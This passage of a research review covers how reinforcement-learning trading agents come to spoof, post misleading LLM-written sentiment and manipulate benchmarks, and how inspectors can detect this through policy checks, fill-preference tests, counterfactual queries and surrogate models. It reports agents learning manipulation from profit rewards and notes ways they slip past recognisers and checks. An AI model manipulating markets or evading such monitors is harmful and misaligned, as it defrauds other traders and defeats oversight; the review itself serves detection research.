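Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, kept the false order fixed and let the agent learn what price to set for its genuine order. Their market has a single asset whose true value fluctuates around 100,000. Each simulation lasts 10,000 steps and includes 24 ordinary traders, a market maker and a spoofer.

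Half of the ordinary traders use a strategy called zero intelligence. They set their prices using an estimate of the asset's final value, their private benefit from holding it and a random profit margin, and they ignore the order book. The other half use heuristic belief learning (HBL), which estimates how likely an order at each price is to fill, based on recent orders.

The spoofer arrives about every 50 steps and cancels its earlier orders. It then places a buy order for 200 units one price step below the best bid, and a sell order for one unit. The learning agent decides only how far above its estimate of the final value to price the sell order, from 1 to 200 price steps. It observes the following:

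- the time left, the best bid and ask, and its estimate of the final value
- the latest movement of the midpoint, recent volatility and a measure of price momentum
- the imbalance between buying and selling, measured both by volume and by number of orders

Its reward between two arrivals, *k* steps apart, is

u = (r_T qₜ₊ₖ + cashₜ₊ₖ) − (r_T qₜ + cashₜ)

where r_T is the true value at the end of the simulation and *q* is the agent's inventory. These rewards add up to the agent's final profit. The reward contains nothing about spoofing, yet the manipulation is built in because the agent cannot leave out the false order.

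The agent trained for 2,500 simulations with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard method that adjusts the policy in small steps. It was compared with a baseline spoofer that always sells one price step above its estimate, and with a tuned spoofer whose fixed offset was chosen by testing multiples of 10. The same markets were also run without a spoofer. The results are averages over 40,000 simulations.

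They varied liquidity by changing the market maker's spread and the gaps between its successive orders. Smaller values mean more liquidity. The table shows the tuned spoofer's best offset in each market, and how much more the spoofer earned when it arrived every 50 steps instead of about every 167.

| Market maker's spread | Gap between its orders | Best offset | Extra profit from faster arrival |
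|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 10 | 34.5% |
| 16 | 50 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 20.6% |
| 64 | 10 | 40 | 32.7% |
| 64 | 50 | 80 | 21.1% |
| 64 | 100 | 110 | 16.4% |
| 256 | 10 | 100 | 14.2% |
| 256 | 50 | 110 | 18.7% |
| 256 | 100 | 140 | 12.6% |

All three spoofers made a profit in all nine markets. The learned and tuned versions earned considerably more than the baseline, especially where liquidity was low. The tuned spoofer sold often at a small profit in liquid markets and less often at a larger profit in illiquid ones. Speed mattered most in liquid markets, where profit depended on the number of sales. A slow spoofer also had more of its false buy order filled before it could cancel.

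Gu and colleagues suggest that spoofers switch between the two styles at a critical level of liquidity. The evidence for a sharp switch is limited. The best offsets, from smallest to largest, are 10, 40, 40, 80, 100, 100, 110, 110 and 140, and the gap between the two groups, from 40 to 80, is only a little larger than the gap from 10 to 40. The tuned spoofer sold about 1.5 units more in the three most liquid markets than in the others, which supports the idea somewhat better. Both the offsets and the sales describe the tuned spoofer, so they are more direct evidence of what works in each market than of what the learning agent did.

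The comparison also doesn't show how much of the profit came from spoofing. A seller who asks for 10 price steps more than an asset's expected final value makes a profit on average even without a large false buy order. Isolating the effect of the false buy order would have required a market where a seller had the same choice of prices but didn't place that order. The markets without a spoofer can't serve this purpose because they don't include the seller either.

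### How the simulated traders use the book

The false order works through the formula that HBL traders use to estimate their chance of buying at a price *p*:

f(p) = (T + A) / (T + A + R)

T counts recent buy orders at *p* or lower that led to a trade, A counts sell orders at *p* or lower, and R counts buy orders at *p* or higher that failed to fill. An unfilled order counts for more over time, from 0.1 of a failed order after 50 steps to a whole one after 500.

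Suppose T + A is 6 and R is 2 at a price just below the false order. The trader estimates a 75% chance of buying there. If each of the 200 units in the false order counts separately, they add 20 to R after 50 steps, and the estimate falls to 6/28, or about 21%.

The trader chooses the bid with the highest expected profit, which is the profit multiplied by the estimated chance that the bid fills. If buying at the lower price would earn 100, the false order reduces the expected profit from 75 to 21. A bid 10 steps higher, above the false order, would earn only 90, but the false order does not reduce its chance of filling. If that chance is 80%, the expected profit is 72. The trader therefore switches from the lower bid to the higher one, and the spoofer can sell at a better price.

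A market maker with many sell orders near the true value limits this effect in two ways. Its sell orders increase A, which partly restores the estimate at lower prices. They also compete with the spoofer's sell order, because buyers take the cheapest offer first.

Zero-intelligence traders never use this formula, so the false order cannot mislead them. They gained from the spoofer in all nine markets because the misled HBL traders paid them higher prices. HBL traders lost money to the learned and tuned spoofers but usually gained from the baseline spoofer, which priced its sell orders low enough to more than offset the HBL traders' higher bids. Harm to other traders is therefore an unreliable sign of spoofing, even in a market where the researchers know that every large buy order is false.

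The result depends on how many traders of each kind the researchers include. With only zero-intelligence traders, spoofing would look harmless. Gu and colleagues used equal numbers of each kind, whereas Wang and colleagues let the traders choose. To do this, Wang and colleagues simulated many combinations of strategies and looked for ones in which no trader could do better by switching. In a range of markets without spoofing, traders preferred HBL because the order book contains useful information. Adding a spoofer made HBL less common but did not eliminate it. This makes it more plausible that real traders would keep using the book despite some spoofing, although the simulated traders could choose only from the strategies the researchers provided.

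Wang and colleagues also tested defences. One is a variant of HBL that ignores orders at price levels where false orders are likely. In another, the exchange hides from all traders the price levels closest to the best bid and ask. Under some conditions, this reduced manipulation and benefited traders overall. A spoofer could send test orders to find the hidden prices, but doing so cost it more than it gained.

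A spoofer that always places its false order one step below the best bid cannot adapt to traders who ignore that level. An agent that chooses the price and size of all its orders might move the false order to another level. Experiments with a fixed false order may therefore overstate how well such defences work against a learning agent.

### Misleading posts

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), David Byrd, whose earlier agent had learned to spoof, gave a new agent a way to influence other traders but did not tell the agent what to use it for.

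The simulated exchange replays historical orders for Nasdaq stocks and can also execute the agent's orders. The agent observes its holdings, its open orders and a series of recent snapshots of the order book. About every 30 seconds, it chooses how many shares to buy or sell and a sentiment between −1 (extremely negative) and 1 (extremely positive). A language model then writes a social-media post that expresses this sentiment and comments on recent orders. The agent's reward is the percentage change in its portfolio's value, so it gets no direct reward for a persuasive or misleading post.

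The sentiment does not have to match the trade. For example, the agent can sell shares while the language model publishes an enthusiastic post about them. The agent learns both choices from the same reward, so any connection between them comes from their joint effect on profit.

The historical orders cannot react to posts, so Byrd added a trader that can. About once a minute, this sentiment trader reads a random sample of posts and classifies each as positive, neutral or negative. It then trades on the assumption that the price will follow the prevailing opinion. Most posts in its feed come from simulated analysts and traders, and Byrd can switch the learning agent's posts on or off.

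Byrd trained the agent with a refinement of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient. He first tested it without the sentiment trader, on nine securities over five days. It made an average profit on all nine in the data it had trained on, from $18 a day for Intel to $1,040 for Nvidia, but on only four in later data from the same days. The agent therefore did not reliably forecast new prices.

Byrd found that when the agent could publish posts, it learned to increase its profit by manipulating their sentiment. This supports the concern that a profit reward can produce a form of pump-and-dump, although the design makes manipulation easy because the sentiment trader follows a fixed rule and cannot learn to distrust an account whose posts cost it money. Real readers may be more cautious, and a post also has to compete with news from many other sources.

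### Benchmark manipulation with ordinary trades

A trader can manipulate a market without false orders or false statements if another holding gives it a motive. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studies a single manipulator in a simulated market with many other traders. The manipulator had an outside holding whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from trades in that market. Its strategy came from either zero intelligence or deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks). Gu and colleagues cite this line of work to illustrate that a learning agent can find manipulative practices when profit is its only goal.

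The outside holding has to be large enough for its gain to cover the trading losses. Suppose the benchmark is the average price per unit traded during a day. Other traders exchange 95 units at 100, which is also the asset's true value, and the manipulator buys 5 units at 100.40. It loses 5 × 0.40 = 2.00 on the purchases, and the benchmark rises to 100.02. If the outside holding consists of 100 units that each pay the benchmark price, the manipulator gains 100 × 0.02 = 2.00 and breaks even. With 1,000 units, it gains 20.00, for a net profit of 18.00.

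The break-even holding equals the day's trading volume, 100 units. If the manipulator buys *n* units at a price *d* too high, and the others trade N units, it loses *nd* and raises the average by *nd* / (N + *n*). Its holding therefore has to exceed N + *n* units, the day's volume, for the manipulation to profit. This is true for any *n* and *d*, as long as the other trades stay the same. Benchmarks from thinly traded markets are the easiest to exploit, because a small holding is enough.

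In the simulations, the manipulator made less money from trading and significantly more from the benchmark. The combined trading profit of everyone in the market also fell, but the total rose when Shearer and Rauterberg included the benchmark gains. They conclude that, under natural assumptions, the manipulation harms the market and anyone whose holdings pay out when the benchmark moves the other way, even if they have never traded in that market.

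The researchers recognised the manipulation by comparing gains in the market with gains on the benchmark. An inspector would need information about the outside holding to do the same.

The other traders in this market all used zero-intelligence strategies, which ignore the order book. Spoofing therefore could not have misled them, but the manipulator could still profit by moving the benchmark, because its own trades were used to calculate it.

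The holding is the remaining built-in element. An agent rewarded only for its trading account has no reason to lose money there to move a benchmark. But a firm could unintentionally create that motive by training an agent on the profit of a whole portfolio that includes contracts tied to prices the agent can influence.

### What counts as manipulation in a simulation

Testing a detector requires examples of trading known to be manipulative and examples known to be innocent. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* notes that public market data have no such labels. Court cases provide some, but only for traders who were caught, and even in a well-documented case the effect of the trading can remain in dispute. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts, including market manipulation. He had allegedly placed orders worth about $200 million and modified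 or replaced them 19,000 times before the crash of May 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed. The US derivatives regulator held him responsible for significant order imbalances, but Wang and colleagues point to later research that casts doubt on whether he helped cause the crash.

A simulation avoids much of this uncertainty. Gu and colleagues know the asset's true value, and they know which orders are false because they programmed them. They can also run the same kind of market without the spoofer and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a real trading day.

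These advantages are greatest when the manipulation is built in. If an agent can place only ordinary orders, the simulation records its actions but doesn't label them, so the researchers have to decide what counts as manipulation. Cartea and colleagues look for a specific sequence in the policy. Tsaknaki and colleagues look for profit from the agent's own effect on prices, and Shearer and Rauterberg look for losses in one market that lead to profits elsewhere. A detector trained on built-in spoofing may therefore have accurate labels for a routine that a real learning agent would never use, while labels for the more realistic examples depend on the researchers' definition of manipulation.

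An agent's label can also be misleading. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* trains an agent called a "manipulator" on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The agent chooses whether to be fully invested, half invested or not invested, and receives a bonus for changing its position often. These frequent changes are intended as a simple stand-in for practices such as wash trading, in which a trader trades with itself to create the appearance of activity.

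The agents cannot affect prices, and each trains in a separate environment with no other traders to mislead. The manipulator had fewer periods of heavy losses than the other two types of agent, but those periods lasted longest. The evidence for this is one training run for each configuration and visual inspection of charts. The manipulator earns a bonus for frequent trading, so the result provides no evidence that a reward for profit leads to manipulation.

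### Markets with many learning agents

Most of these experiments have a single learning agent in a market whose other participants follow fixed rules. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) examines what happens when many agents learn at once. While learning, each agent tries trades that are not yet profitable, which adds noise to the price and makes it harder for the other agents to tell which of their own actions worked. The simulated agents behaved broadly as a theoretical benchmark predicted, but when there were many of them, their profits were lower, prices contained less information, and the market was less liquid.

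The study is about trading in general, so its implications for manipulation are uncertain. Noise would make it harder for an agent to notice that a false order led to a better sale several steps later, but lower liquidity made spoofing more profitable in the markets of Gu and colleagues. Cartea and colleagues' work with two market makers shows that manipulation can survive when several agents learn together. An agent's behaviour in a test market where it is the only learner is therefore an uncertain guide to how often it would manipulate in a market with many learners.

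## Inspecting a policy directly

How much an inspector can learn about a trading agent depends on the access the firm gives. The firm may hand over the full policy with its value function, let the inspector query the policy, or only let the inspector run the agent in a test market.

### Levels of access

An inspector who has the full policy can find the action for any state. If the agent has a value function, the inspector can also find the estimated reward. This is easiest when the policy is a table. For a neural network, the inspector can still calculate how strongly each input affects the output.

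With query access, the inspector submits a state and receives an action, without seeing how the policy chose it. This is enough to examine a small policy one state at a time, although the expected rewards stay hidden. The firm must disclose every input the policy uses, including any record of the agent's own recent orders, because otherwise the inspector can't describe a state completely. Policies that choose actions at random need repeated queries. If an action has a probability of about 10%, estimating that probability to within two percentage points takes nearly 900 queries.

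In a test market, the inspector observes only the agent's orders, so the firm can supply a sealed program and the inspector doesn't need to know its inputs. Running the agent also shows how sequences of orders affect prices and other traders, which a list of actions does not. However, the agent visits only some of its possible states, and the result depends on how realistically the simulated traders respond. For example, if none of them read the order book, a test based on profit would miss spoofing.

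### Checking a policy table state by state

An inspector can search a policy table completely for manipulative sequences:

1. List the states in which the agent can start trading.
2. Look up the action in each state and add every state that can follow, both if the order fills and if it doesn't. Repeat until no new states appear.
3. In each state on the list, establish whether the agent aims to buy or to sell, and mark any large order against that aim.
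4. For each marked order, look up the action in every following state in which the order has tilted the book. Flag the pair if that action is a limit order that serves the aim.

For the market maker of Cartea and colleagues, the search covers fewer than 200 transitions if inventory can range from −5 to 5 shares. There are 33 combinations of inventory and book state, and at most six states can follow each one. The inspector needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

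In a hypothetical example, a market maker holds one share in a neutral book and stops trading once it has none. The book becomes buy-heavy at the next step, either because of the agent's large order or by chance.

| State | Flagged policy | Innocent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral book, 1 share | Large buy order | Ordinary buy order |
| Buy-heavy book, 1 share | Ordinary sell order | Ordinary sell order |
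| Buy-heavy book, 2 shares | Ordinary sell order | Ordinary sell order |

Because the agent holds a share, it aims to sell, and the large buy order goes against that aim. The agent then places a sell order whether the buy order fills, leaving it with two shares, or doesn't, leaving it with one. The check therefore flags the policy in both cases. García Arenas calls the case without a fill type I manipulation and the case with a fill type II.

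The innocent policy also buys before it sells, but it passes the check because its first order is too small to unbalance the order book. A large buy order followed by another buy order would also pass, because the agent would not be using the imbalance to sell.

The check depends on knowing the agent's aim. With a value function, the inspector can see which inventory level has the highest value and treat a return to that level as the aim. When the agent is already at that level, its aim is unclear, and García Arenas leaves this case out. If that level is zero, an agent with no shares could place a large buy order and then a sell order without triggering a flag.

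An agent could also escape detection by waiting a step between the two orders. Allowing a longer gap would catch this, but it would also catch more ordinary trading, since a market maker that buys will usually sell soon afterwards. If the policy is random, the inspector can multiply the probabilities of the two orders. For example, an agent that places the large buy order 10% of the time and the sell order 80% of the time completes the sequence on 8% of its visits to the starting state, provided the book tilts.

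### The fill-preference test

The state-by-state check flags a sequence whether or not the agent gains when its large order fills. To find out which, García Arenas compares the agent's expected payoff in the two cases. For a market maker with *q* shares, if the large order always tilts the book and at most one share of it fills, the payoffs are:

- with a fill: ϑ/2 − α(q + 1)² + γV(BH, q + 1)
- without a fill: −αq² + γV(BH, q)

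As before, ϑ is the spread, α the inventory aversion, γ the discount factor and V(BH, q) the value of holding *q* shares in a buy-heavy book. A fill earns half the spread but leaves the agent with an extra share. The agent's expected payoff is higher without the fill if the expected cost of holding and selling that share is more than half the spread.

Suppose the flagged policy trades in a market with a spread of 1 cent, so each filled limit order earns 0.5 cents. The book stays buy-heavy after the large order, and a sell order fills with a probability of 20% at each step. On average, the agent goes through four unsuccessful steps before each sale. With no discounting, the payoffs in cents are then:

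- with a fill: 1.5 − 25α, from one purchase and two sales
- without a fill: 0.5 − 5α, from a single sale

| Inventory aversion α | Payoff with a fill | Payoff without a fill | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Fill |
| 0.08 | −0.50 | 0.10 | No fill |

The preference changes at α = 0.05. Under Cartea and colleagues' definition, the more averse agent is spoofing and the less averse one is manipulating the market for a round trip.

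An ordinary market maker that quotes on both sides places each order for the chance of a fill. If an agent places an order but would be better off if it went unfilled, the benefit must come from something other than the trade, and in this model the only other source is the order's effect on the book.

Both agents in the table follow the same policy and would place the same orders in the same market. Only their rewards differ, so the test requires the value function or the reward itself, because the order record and the list of actions are not enough to distinguish them.

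The result also depends on what the reward includes. With no inventory penalty, every fill in this model earns half the spread, so the agent always prefers to be filled. In a real market, an agent rewarded only for profit can still prefer not to be filled, because the price may drop after it buys.

García Arenas argues that manipulation for a round trip is not just market making. A large order has the same immediate payoff as an order for one share, so a market maker that didn't want to tilt the book would have no reason to choose the large one. This argument holds only because the model lets at most one share fill. On a real exchange, a firm might place a large order because it wants to buy many shares.

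### Preference and intent

García Arenas uses the fill preference to determine the intention behind an order. An inspector can calculate this preference without asking anyone to explain the trade afterwards. The calculation also covers orders that expire by themselves, which a definition based on intent to cancel could miss.

But a trader can prefer that its order not be filled without wanting to mislead anyone. Some exchanges require market makers to quote both buy and sell prices throughout the day. A market maker that already holds too many shares still has to offer to buy more, even though it would rather nobody accepted.

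Another comparison can separate this case from spoofing. The inspector recalculates the payoffs on the assumption that other traders ignore the large order. Suppose that in the example's neutral book, buy and sell orders each fill with a probability of 10% per step, and that the book stays neutral if nobody reacts. For the agent with α = 0.08, the expected payoffs are:

| First action | Expected payoff (cents) |
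|---|---|
| Large buy order, if others react | 0.04 |
| Large buy order, if others ignore it | −0.52 |
| Ordinary sell order | −0.22 |

The large order is better than an ordinary sell order only if other traders react to it. The market maker with a duty to quote would place its buy order whether or not they react. This comparison is closer to the idea of misleading others than the fill preference is, but it needs a model of how the market would behave if other traders did not react.

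Even then, the agent has learned only that a certain action tends to lead to a profitable state. It may have no representation of other traders or their beliefs. The calculation also doesn't show what the people who trained the agent knew, which matters if a court has to decide whether the preference is evidence of intent.

### Errors in the value function

García Arenas calculated the payoffs for an optimal policy in a market whose rules were known. A trained agent has only estimates of them, which are likely to be least accurate where the test relies on them. If 10% of large orders fill, an agent that places 1,000 of them gets only about 100 fills, spread over many states.

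The learning method can also add noise. In Byrd's version of Q-learning, each new outcome always moves the estimate by at least 10% of the difference between them. After many visits to a state, the last ten outcomes make up about 65% of the estimate, so one unusual fill can change it noticeably.

A network that estimates the value of each action creates a further difficulty, because its estimate for a large order averages the cases where the order fills and the cases where it doesn't. To separate the two, the inspector has to look up the values of the states that follow each outcome and add the immediate rewards.

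The learning traders in *Deep Learning to Trade* showed the same qualitative patterns as the theoretical benchmark, but the magnitudes sometimes differed. The study did not compare value estimates. If the same is true of them, the sign of a large difference between two estimates is more trustworthy than its exact size.

The agent's estimate that a fill would reduce its payoff can explain why it placed the order even if the estimate is wrong, because the agent acted on it. To find out whether the agent does better without a fill, the inspector can start a test market many times from the same state, forcing the large order to fill in half of the runs and preventing it from filling in the rest. If the true difference in average payoff is 0.6 cents and the payoff of a single run has a standard deviation of 5 cents, about 560 runs of each kind would make the difference twice its standard error.

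### Counterfactual queries to neural policies

A neural policy usually has too many possible states to check them all. The inspector can instead use counterfactual queries, which change one input while keeping the others fixed, and compare the resulting orders.

Inventory is a natural input to change. With a neutral order book, the inspector might set inventory first to 2 shares and then to −2. A large buy order when inventory is 2, or a large sell order when it is −2, would go against a market maker's aim of returning to zero. The inspector can then make the book buy-heavy, keeping inventory at 2, to see whether the policy places a sell order.

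An inspector can test for benchmark manipulation by changing the outside holding that the policy takes as input. Suppose an agent trades a share just before the close, and its firm also has contracts that pay more when the closing price rises. The inspector raises the number of contracts from 0 to 1,000 and keeps everything else the same. If the agent then buys more shares, hedging can't explain it, because a firm hedges such contracts by selling shares. Shearer and Rauterberg recognised benchmark manipulation from gains and losses after the trades, but this test could reveal the same motive before the agent trades.

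This works only if the holding is one of the policy's inputs. An agent that had the same outside holding throughout its training may have learned to trade in ways that benefit it without observing it. The inspector would then need to compare the agent with a second one trained without the holding.

Large state spaces limit what queries can establish about a policy. A policy with ten inputs that each take 20 values has about 10 trillion states, and querying all of them at a million per second would take nearly four months. With 20 such inputs, a complete search is impossible.

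Random sampling helps detect common behaviour. If 3,000 randomly chosen states produce no suspicious order, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of states drawn in the same way would produce one. But an agent that trades once a second makes 23,400 decisions in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 23 suspicious orders a day. The sample also provides little information about behaviour in rare conditions, such as an unusually thin book just before the close.

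Changing one input at a time can miss manipulation that occurs only under a combination of conditions. For example, an agent might buy aggressively only when the outside holding is large, the book is thin and the close is near. Some changes also create impossible states, such as when the inspector alters the imbalance but not the volumes it is calculated from. The network will still output an order, but the order may have little to do with how the agent trades. Starting from recorded market states and changing related inputs together makes impossible states less likely.

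*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* uses a related method, SHAP, to check whether its trading agents rely on the signals that their objectives imply. For a given state, SHAP divides the difference between a network's output and its average output among the inputs. This can show that volume imbalance strongly affects an agent's orders. But imbalance matters both to a trader who reacts to the order book and to one who has just created the imbalance with their own orders, so the attribution alone doesn't identify spoofing.

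When the market model is known, an inspector can also compare a neural policy with the most profitable manipulation. Tsaknaki and colleagues started their numerical optimiser from 500 random points because the problem has no simple solution, and the results varied with the starting point. A policy could therefore profit from manipulation without closely resembling the best plan the optimiser found, so its average cash flow is a more direct test than resemblance.

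### Byrd's recogniser and test market

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd judged agents by the orders they placed in a test market. The market had 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders who compared the price with their own estimate of the share's value, and 10 order-book traders who used the book to predict short-term price moves. The experimental agent had the fastest connection to the exchange.

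Byrd began with a hand-written spoofer that bought shares, placed buy orders just below the best bid, waited for the price to rise, then sold the shares and cancelled the orders. The simulations covered 1,160 market days and included different settings and an honest version of the trader for comparison. Spoofing was profitable and hurt the order-book traders. The other traders gained slightly, presumably because the order-book traders could no longer exploit them as much.

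These simulations supplied the examples for a recogniser, a neural network that scores a sequence of 20 actions by one trader from 0 (not spoofing) to 1 (spoofing). Of the 2,611,707 sequences, 84,666 (about 3.2%) came from the active spoofer. Byrd set aside a fifth of the sequences for the final test.

Each action had four features: its type (order or cancellation), direction (buy or sell), price and quantity. In an early comparison, a recogniser that used only type had a precision of 0.968 and a recall of 0.999. Precision is the share of flagged sequences that are spoofing, and recall is the share of spoofing sequences that are flagged. Using only price was no better than guessing. The final recogniser used only type and direction and made 36 false alarms and one miss, for a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 1.000 after rounding.

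These figures measure how well the network recognises variations of one hand-written strategy, which produced all the positive examples. Byrd shuffled the sequences before dividing them into training and test sets, so similar sequences probably appeared in both. The network also ignores quantity and price, which help determine whether an order can mislead anyone.

Precision would fall if spoofing were rarer. The recogniser flagged about 7 in every 100,000 innocent sequences. At that rate, if only one sequence in 10,000 were spoofing, about four in ten alarms would be false. Real market makers, who constantly cancel orders, might cause many more false alarms.

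### Fixed policies and learning agents

Byrd next wrote two fixed policies using the states and actions later given to the learning agent. The honest policy buys when the price is favourable, sells when it reaches its profit target and never places a waiting order. The spoofing policy also buys at a favourable price. While it holds the shares, it places buy orders just below the market and renews them when the price moves. It sells when it reaches its profit target or its loss limit, then cancels the buy orders.

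An inspector could identify the spoofing from these rules alone, because the agent places waiting buy orders only while it owns shares it is trying to sell. The recogniser had to detect the spoofing from the resulting orders. The recogniser's average score, or activation, was 0.842 for the spoofing policy and 0.000 for the honest one.

Byrd then tested learning agents. A restricted agent could only buy at once, sell or do nothing, and it learned to make a small profit with an activation of practically zero. An unconstrained agent with all six actions had an average activation of 0.755. Its daily profit varied with the size of its waiting orders, from $23,644 with 750 shares to $120,997 with 1,500. It earned more than the original hand-written spoofer at four of the six sizes tested.

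To discourage spoofing, Byrd used the recogniser in two ways. In reward shaping, the agent's reward for closing a profitable position is multiplied by 1 − Θ, where Θ is the recogniser's score. With a score of 0.9, a profit of $1,000 counts as only $100. In action reranking, the recogniser scores each possible next action together with the agent's recent ones, and the agent chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

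exp[Q(s, a)(1 − Θₐ)]

where Θₐ is the score if the agent takes that action.

| Agent | Activation | Average daily profit ($) | Order-book traders' average result ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
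| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Both methods reduced activation by at least 90% while keeping profits about 40 times those of the fixed honest policy. They also eliminated the unconstrained learner's rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when false orders filled by accident.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents kept 30 to 40% of the spoofers' profit. That figure depends on the comparison, because the table gives the unconstrained learner's profit for orders of 2,500 shares, its second-worst result. The guided agents earned only 17 to 18% of its best profit.

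The order-book traders' losses raise a more serious doubt. These traders lost about 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the fixed honest policy, and more than half of what they lost to the fixed spoofing policy. The fastest of them gained about $2,000 a day with the honest policy but lost more than $10,000 with the guided agents. Such losses would be expected if the guided agents had learned a form of spoofing that the recogniser misses. There could be an innocent explanation, such as more profitable use of genuine waiting orders, but activation can't show which explanation is right because the same recogniser guided and graded the agents. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the recogniser detects.

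Inspecting the policies could help decide between these explanations. The agent trained with reward shaping stores its policy in a small table, so an inspector could check whether it still places buy orders while it owns shares, and what it does with those orders after a sale. For the agent with action reranking, the inspector would also need the recogniser and the agent's recent actions, since both affect its choices. Byrd reports the agents' activation and profits, but not the orders they placed or the contents of their tables.

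The reranking formula can also make a flagged action more likely when its value is negative, because multiplying a negative value by a small number brings it closer to zero. Suppose a flagged action has a value of −2 and a score of 0.9, and the only alternative has a value of −1 and a score of 0. Reranking would raise the agent's probability of choosing the flagged action from 27% to 69%. Subtracting a penalty from the value instead would avoid this.

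### Later work

Later work has extended Byrd's experiment more than it has developed direct inspection. No published study seems to apply the state-by-state check or the fill-preference test to a policy that an agent learned by trading in a simulated market. García Arenas examined optimal policies calculated from a model. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* studies misleading posts instead of spoofing.

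In *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, a short student report that has not been peer reviewed, Warlick (2024) replaced the table in Byrd's agent with a deep Q-network. The new agent also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders. But it often learned to profit without spoofing, perhaps because exact prices gave it more information about the market than yes-or-no conditions. The same training method can therefore produce both manipulative and honest policies, so inspecting one trained agent doesn't show that another is honest.

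Warlick also trained a new recogniser, based on the transformer architecture behind modern language models, which reached 99.9% accuracy. Using it took a great deal of computation when several agents shared information and sent orders through different connections to the exchange. If there is no record of which agents work together, a recogniser has to test many possible groups. With groups of up to five, there are 21,699 possibilities for 20 connections and about 79 million for 100.

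Access to the policies would make this easier if the firm also disclosed which agents share information. The inspector could then search those agents' joint states instead of testing every possible group. Two market makers in one order book, each with an inventory between −5 and 5 shares, have 363 joint states. Five such market makers have about 483,000, which a computer can still search in full.

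## Interpretable approximations of a learned policy

When a neural policy has too many states to check one by one, an inspector can fit a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers readable forms such as decision trees, short programs and state machines. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original policy.

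### Fitting a surrogate

The simplest method is plain imitation, or behavioural cloning. The inspector runs the original policy in a test market, records each state and action, and fits a model that predicts the action from the state.

A surrogate made this way can go wrong once it trades on its own. Suppose the original policy always sells before it holds more than 3 shares, so the record contains no state with 4 shares. If the surrogate misses one sale and ends up with 4, it has no example to follow, and its next action may take it further from the recorded states.

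DAGGER, a method from 2011, corrects this with a loop:

1. Run the original policy and record its states and actions.
2. Fit the surrogate to these examples.
3. Let the surrogate trade, record the states it reaches, and query the original policy for the action it would choose in each.
4. Add the new examples to the old ones, fit the surrogate again and return to step 3.

The surrogate's mistakes determine which new states enter the data, and the original policy supplies the correct action for each. The inspector therefore needs to be able to query the policy throughout, whereas plain imitation needs only a record of states and actions. An inspector without access to the policy can still infer a model from the agent's orders, as some surveillance methods do.

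### Decision trees and costly errors

A decision tree is a series of questions about the state, such as whether inventory is above zero. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which names an action, so each path is a rule. For example, two leaves can contain a whole manipulative sequence:

- If inventory is positive and volume imbalance is at most 1/3, place a large buy order.
- If inventory is positive and volume imbalance is above 1/3, place an ordinary sell order.

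Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted the DAGGER loop to trees. Their method, VIPER, gives more weight to states in which a wrong action is costly. The weight of a state *s* is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the original policy from that state and the second term is the value of the worst available action. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws examples from the collected data with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the original policy's value is 5 cents in two states, and the worst action is worth 4 cents in one and −45 cents in the other, the weights are 1 and 50. For policies without a value function, the method uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of Q.

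The weighting makes trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score, counting both questions and leaves as nodes:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (the maximum) | 769 | 7,967 |

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even these trees are larger than they need to be for their performance. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, too many to take in at a glance. But a program can run the state-by-state check on leaves instead of individual states, with at most 148,225 ordered pairs to examine.

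Bastani and colleagues also prove that plain agreement can favour the surrogate that performs worse. In their example, a large prize lies just off the left end of a corridor, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The original policy walks left and turns off one step before the end to reach the larger prize. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the original everywhere except at the turn, but wins nothing. Another that always walks right wins nearly as much as the original, despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere. VIPER's measure, unlike plain agreement, ranks this second surrogate higher.

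Neither surrogate is good enough for finding manipulation. The first leaves out the decisive step, and the second profits in a way the original policy never would. Weighting by value keeps the surrogate's profit close to the agent's but doesn't guarantee that both profit through the same conduct.

### A linear surrogate with a performance bound

In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) fit an even simpler surrogate. The surrogate scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs and converts the scores into probabilities. An inspector can read the rule from the weights.

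They adapt an earlier theorem to limit how much worse the surrogate can perform than the original policy:

J_I − J_E ≥ A − [γ / (2(1 − γ)³)] D²

J_I and J_E are the expected discounted rewards of the surrogate and the original. A is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions in the states that the original visits. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the gain or loss from taking it once and then following the original policy. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The bound assumes that every reward is between −1 and 1.

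The bound is too weak to provide a useful guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000, but the two policies' total rewards can differ by at most 200. The bound improves on that limit only when D is below about 0.02. If both policies are deterministic, disagreeing in even one state makes D at least 1.

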